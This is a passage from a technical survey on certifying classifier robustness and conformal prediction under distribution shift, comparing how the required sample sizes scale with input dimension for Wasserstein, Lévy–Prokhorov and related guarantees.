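The second choice is extremely costly in high dimensions. Let P be uniform on the unit cube, with distance measured by the maximum norm. The points within s of one sample point fill a volume of at most (2s)^d, so the points within s of any of the n sample points fill at most n(2s)^d. For s = ½(2n)^(−1/d), this is half the cube. The other half of P's mass must move farther than s to reach a sample point, and therefore

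W₁(P, P_n) ≥ ¼(2n)^(−1/d).

This holds for every sample. With 10,000 points, R must be at least 0.09 for d = 10 and 0.249 for d = 3,072. Reducing R to 0.01 for d = 10 would take at least 5 × 10^13 points. The same power of n limits how accurately anyone can estimate Wasserstein distances.

A certificate for one classifier needs only an accurate sample average of the expression in square brackets, not a ball that contains P. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and we fix the classifier and λ in advance, the average over 10,000 examples is within 0.014 of its mean with 95% confidence, in any dimension. We can then add λR for whatever shift we want to cover.

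Birrell and Shen extend this to classifiers trained on the same sample. They compare the lowest worst-case loss that a family of classifiers can reach on the sample with the lowest it can reach on P. For losses between 0 and β, the probability that one exceeds the other by 2D + t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/β²), where D measures the size of the family. Suppose that the family has k parameters in a ball of radius 1 and that the loss changes by at most L_Θ times any change in the parameters. For a hard attack budget,

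D ≤ 24·√(2·L_Θ·β·k/n).

Birrell and Shen's bound does not depend on the input dimension or the radius of the ball. They note that an earlier bound for Wasserstein balls contains the factor R^(−(p−1)), which is very large for small R when p > 1. Their bound also covers soft budgets, which let the attacker exceed the limit but add a penalty for doing so.

The theorem requires the loss to be Lipschitz in the input, so it does not apply directly to the error rate, which jumps at the decision boundary. Its constants are also so large that, with L_Θ = β = 1, making 2D at most 0.1 takes about 460,000 examples per parameter, far more than anyone has for a network with millions of parameters. But the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of parameters k, which for a linear classifier is about the number of input coordinates. If we allow all Lipschitz functions of d coordinates,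 the number needed again grows exponentially with d, because no fixed number of parameters describes these functions.

### Lévy–Prokhorov balls

The distributions Q with TV_ε(P, Q) ≤ ρ also form a transport ball, in which ε limits the small moves and ρ limits the fraction of examples that may change arbitrarily. If we treat examples with different labels as more than ε apart, a fixed classifier's accuracy on any such Q is at least

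(certified accuracy at radius ε under P) − ρ.

This is because an example of Q gets the right label if it lies within ε of a correctly classified and certified example of P. The coupling pairs at most a fraction ρ of Q with examples of P more than ε away. The LipNeXt network has 55.8% certified accuracy at 108/255, and subtracting 1.4 points for sampling error and 5 points for ρ = 0.05 leaves its accuracy above 49% on any distribution in the ball.

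Aolaritei and colleagues use these balls for conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels instead of one. A score measures how badly a label fits an input. We compute the scores of n calibration examples with their known labels and choose the threshold so that a fraction 1 − α of the scores are at or below it. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below this threshold. With a small correction for finite n, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α if the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration data.

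Suppose now that the scores shift within a ball with parameters ε and ρ. If an old score is at most q − ε and the paired new score differs from it by at most ε, the new score is at most q. Hence

Pr(new score ≤ q) ≥ Pr(old score ≤ q − ε) − ρ.

To compensate, we take the threshold at level 1 − α + ρ and add ε. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the resulting sets contain the true label with probability at least ⌈n(1 − α + ρ)⌉/(n + 1) − ρ, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For α = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and n = 1,000, this is 89.9%. Because scores are single numbers, the number of calibration examples needed does not depend on the dimension. If the score changes by at most k times the distance an example moves, a ball with parameters ε and ρ for the examples becomes one with parameters kε and ρ for the scores. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same two adjustments to safe planning.

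### Where ε and ρ come from

The guarantee holds only if the new distribution lies in the ball. In their experiments on MNIST and ImageNet, Aolaritei and colleagues created the shift by adding noise of size u to every pixel value and corrupting a fraction p of the labels. They set ρ = p. In theory, ε should be u times the Lipschitz constant of the score, but this gave a very loose bound, so they used 2u. The sets reached the intended coverage in all their tests, though the theorem does not guarantee this for ε = 2u.

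For iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from cameras in changing locations, nobody knows the right values of ε and ρ. Aolaritei and colleagues tried a range of values on the shifted test data, and the smallest prediction sets with 90% coverage contained about 7 of the 182 possible labels. Aolaritei and colleagues needed the true labels of the test photographs to choose the parameters this way, and they leave automatic estimation to future work.

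For a given ε, the smallest valid ρ is TV_ε between the old and the new distribution. The matching estimate T, computed from n examples of each, rarely falls far below this value, so ρ = T + √(ln 20/n) is large enough with 95% confidence in any dimension. In high dimensions, however, T can be close to 1 even when the distribution has not shifted, and once ρ reaches α, the adjusted threshold no longer reliably excludes any label. Learning the size of the shift from the inputs therefore also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with dimension.

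The scores are easier to compare than the inputs. Conformal prediction needs only the largest value of Pr(old score ≤ q − ε) − Pr(new score ≤ q) over all q. With 10,000 scores from each distribution, we can estimate this to within 0.03 with 95% confidence, whatever the dimension of the inputs. But computing the new scores requires true labels from the new distribution, and someone who has 10,000 such labels can recalibrate on them instead. If the shift has not happened yet, we have to assume values for ε and ρ.

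| Claim | Quantity estimated | How the sample size depends on dimension |
|---|---|---|
| The label of this input cannot change within a given radius | None for a Lipschitz bound; the vote share for randomized smoothing | Not at all |
| A fixed classifier has a given certified accuracy | The share of correct and certified inputs | Not at all; 10,000 inputs give ±0.014 |
| A support vector predictor has a given adversarial risk, judged on its own training data | The count s of points on or outside the edge | Only through s |
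| Every classifier has at least a given adversarial error | A lower bound on the optimal adversarial error | Not at all for validity; exponentially for a guarantee that the bound is close to the optimum |
| The optimal adversarial error has a given value | TV_2r between the classes | Exponentially without further assumptions |
| A Wasserstein ball around the sample contains the true distribution | W₁ between the sample and the distribution | Exponentially; the radius shrinks like n^(−1/d) |
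| A family of classifiers has a given lowest worst-case loss over a ball of fixed radius | The worst-case loss | In proportion to the number of parameters |
| Prediction sets keep their coverage for given ε and ρ | A quantile of the calibration scores | Not at all |
| A new distribution lies within given ε and ρ of the old one | TV_ε between the old and new examples | Exponentially without further assumptions |
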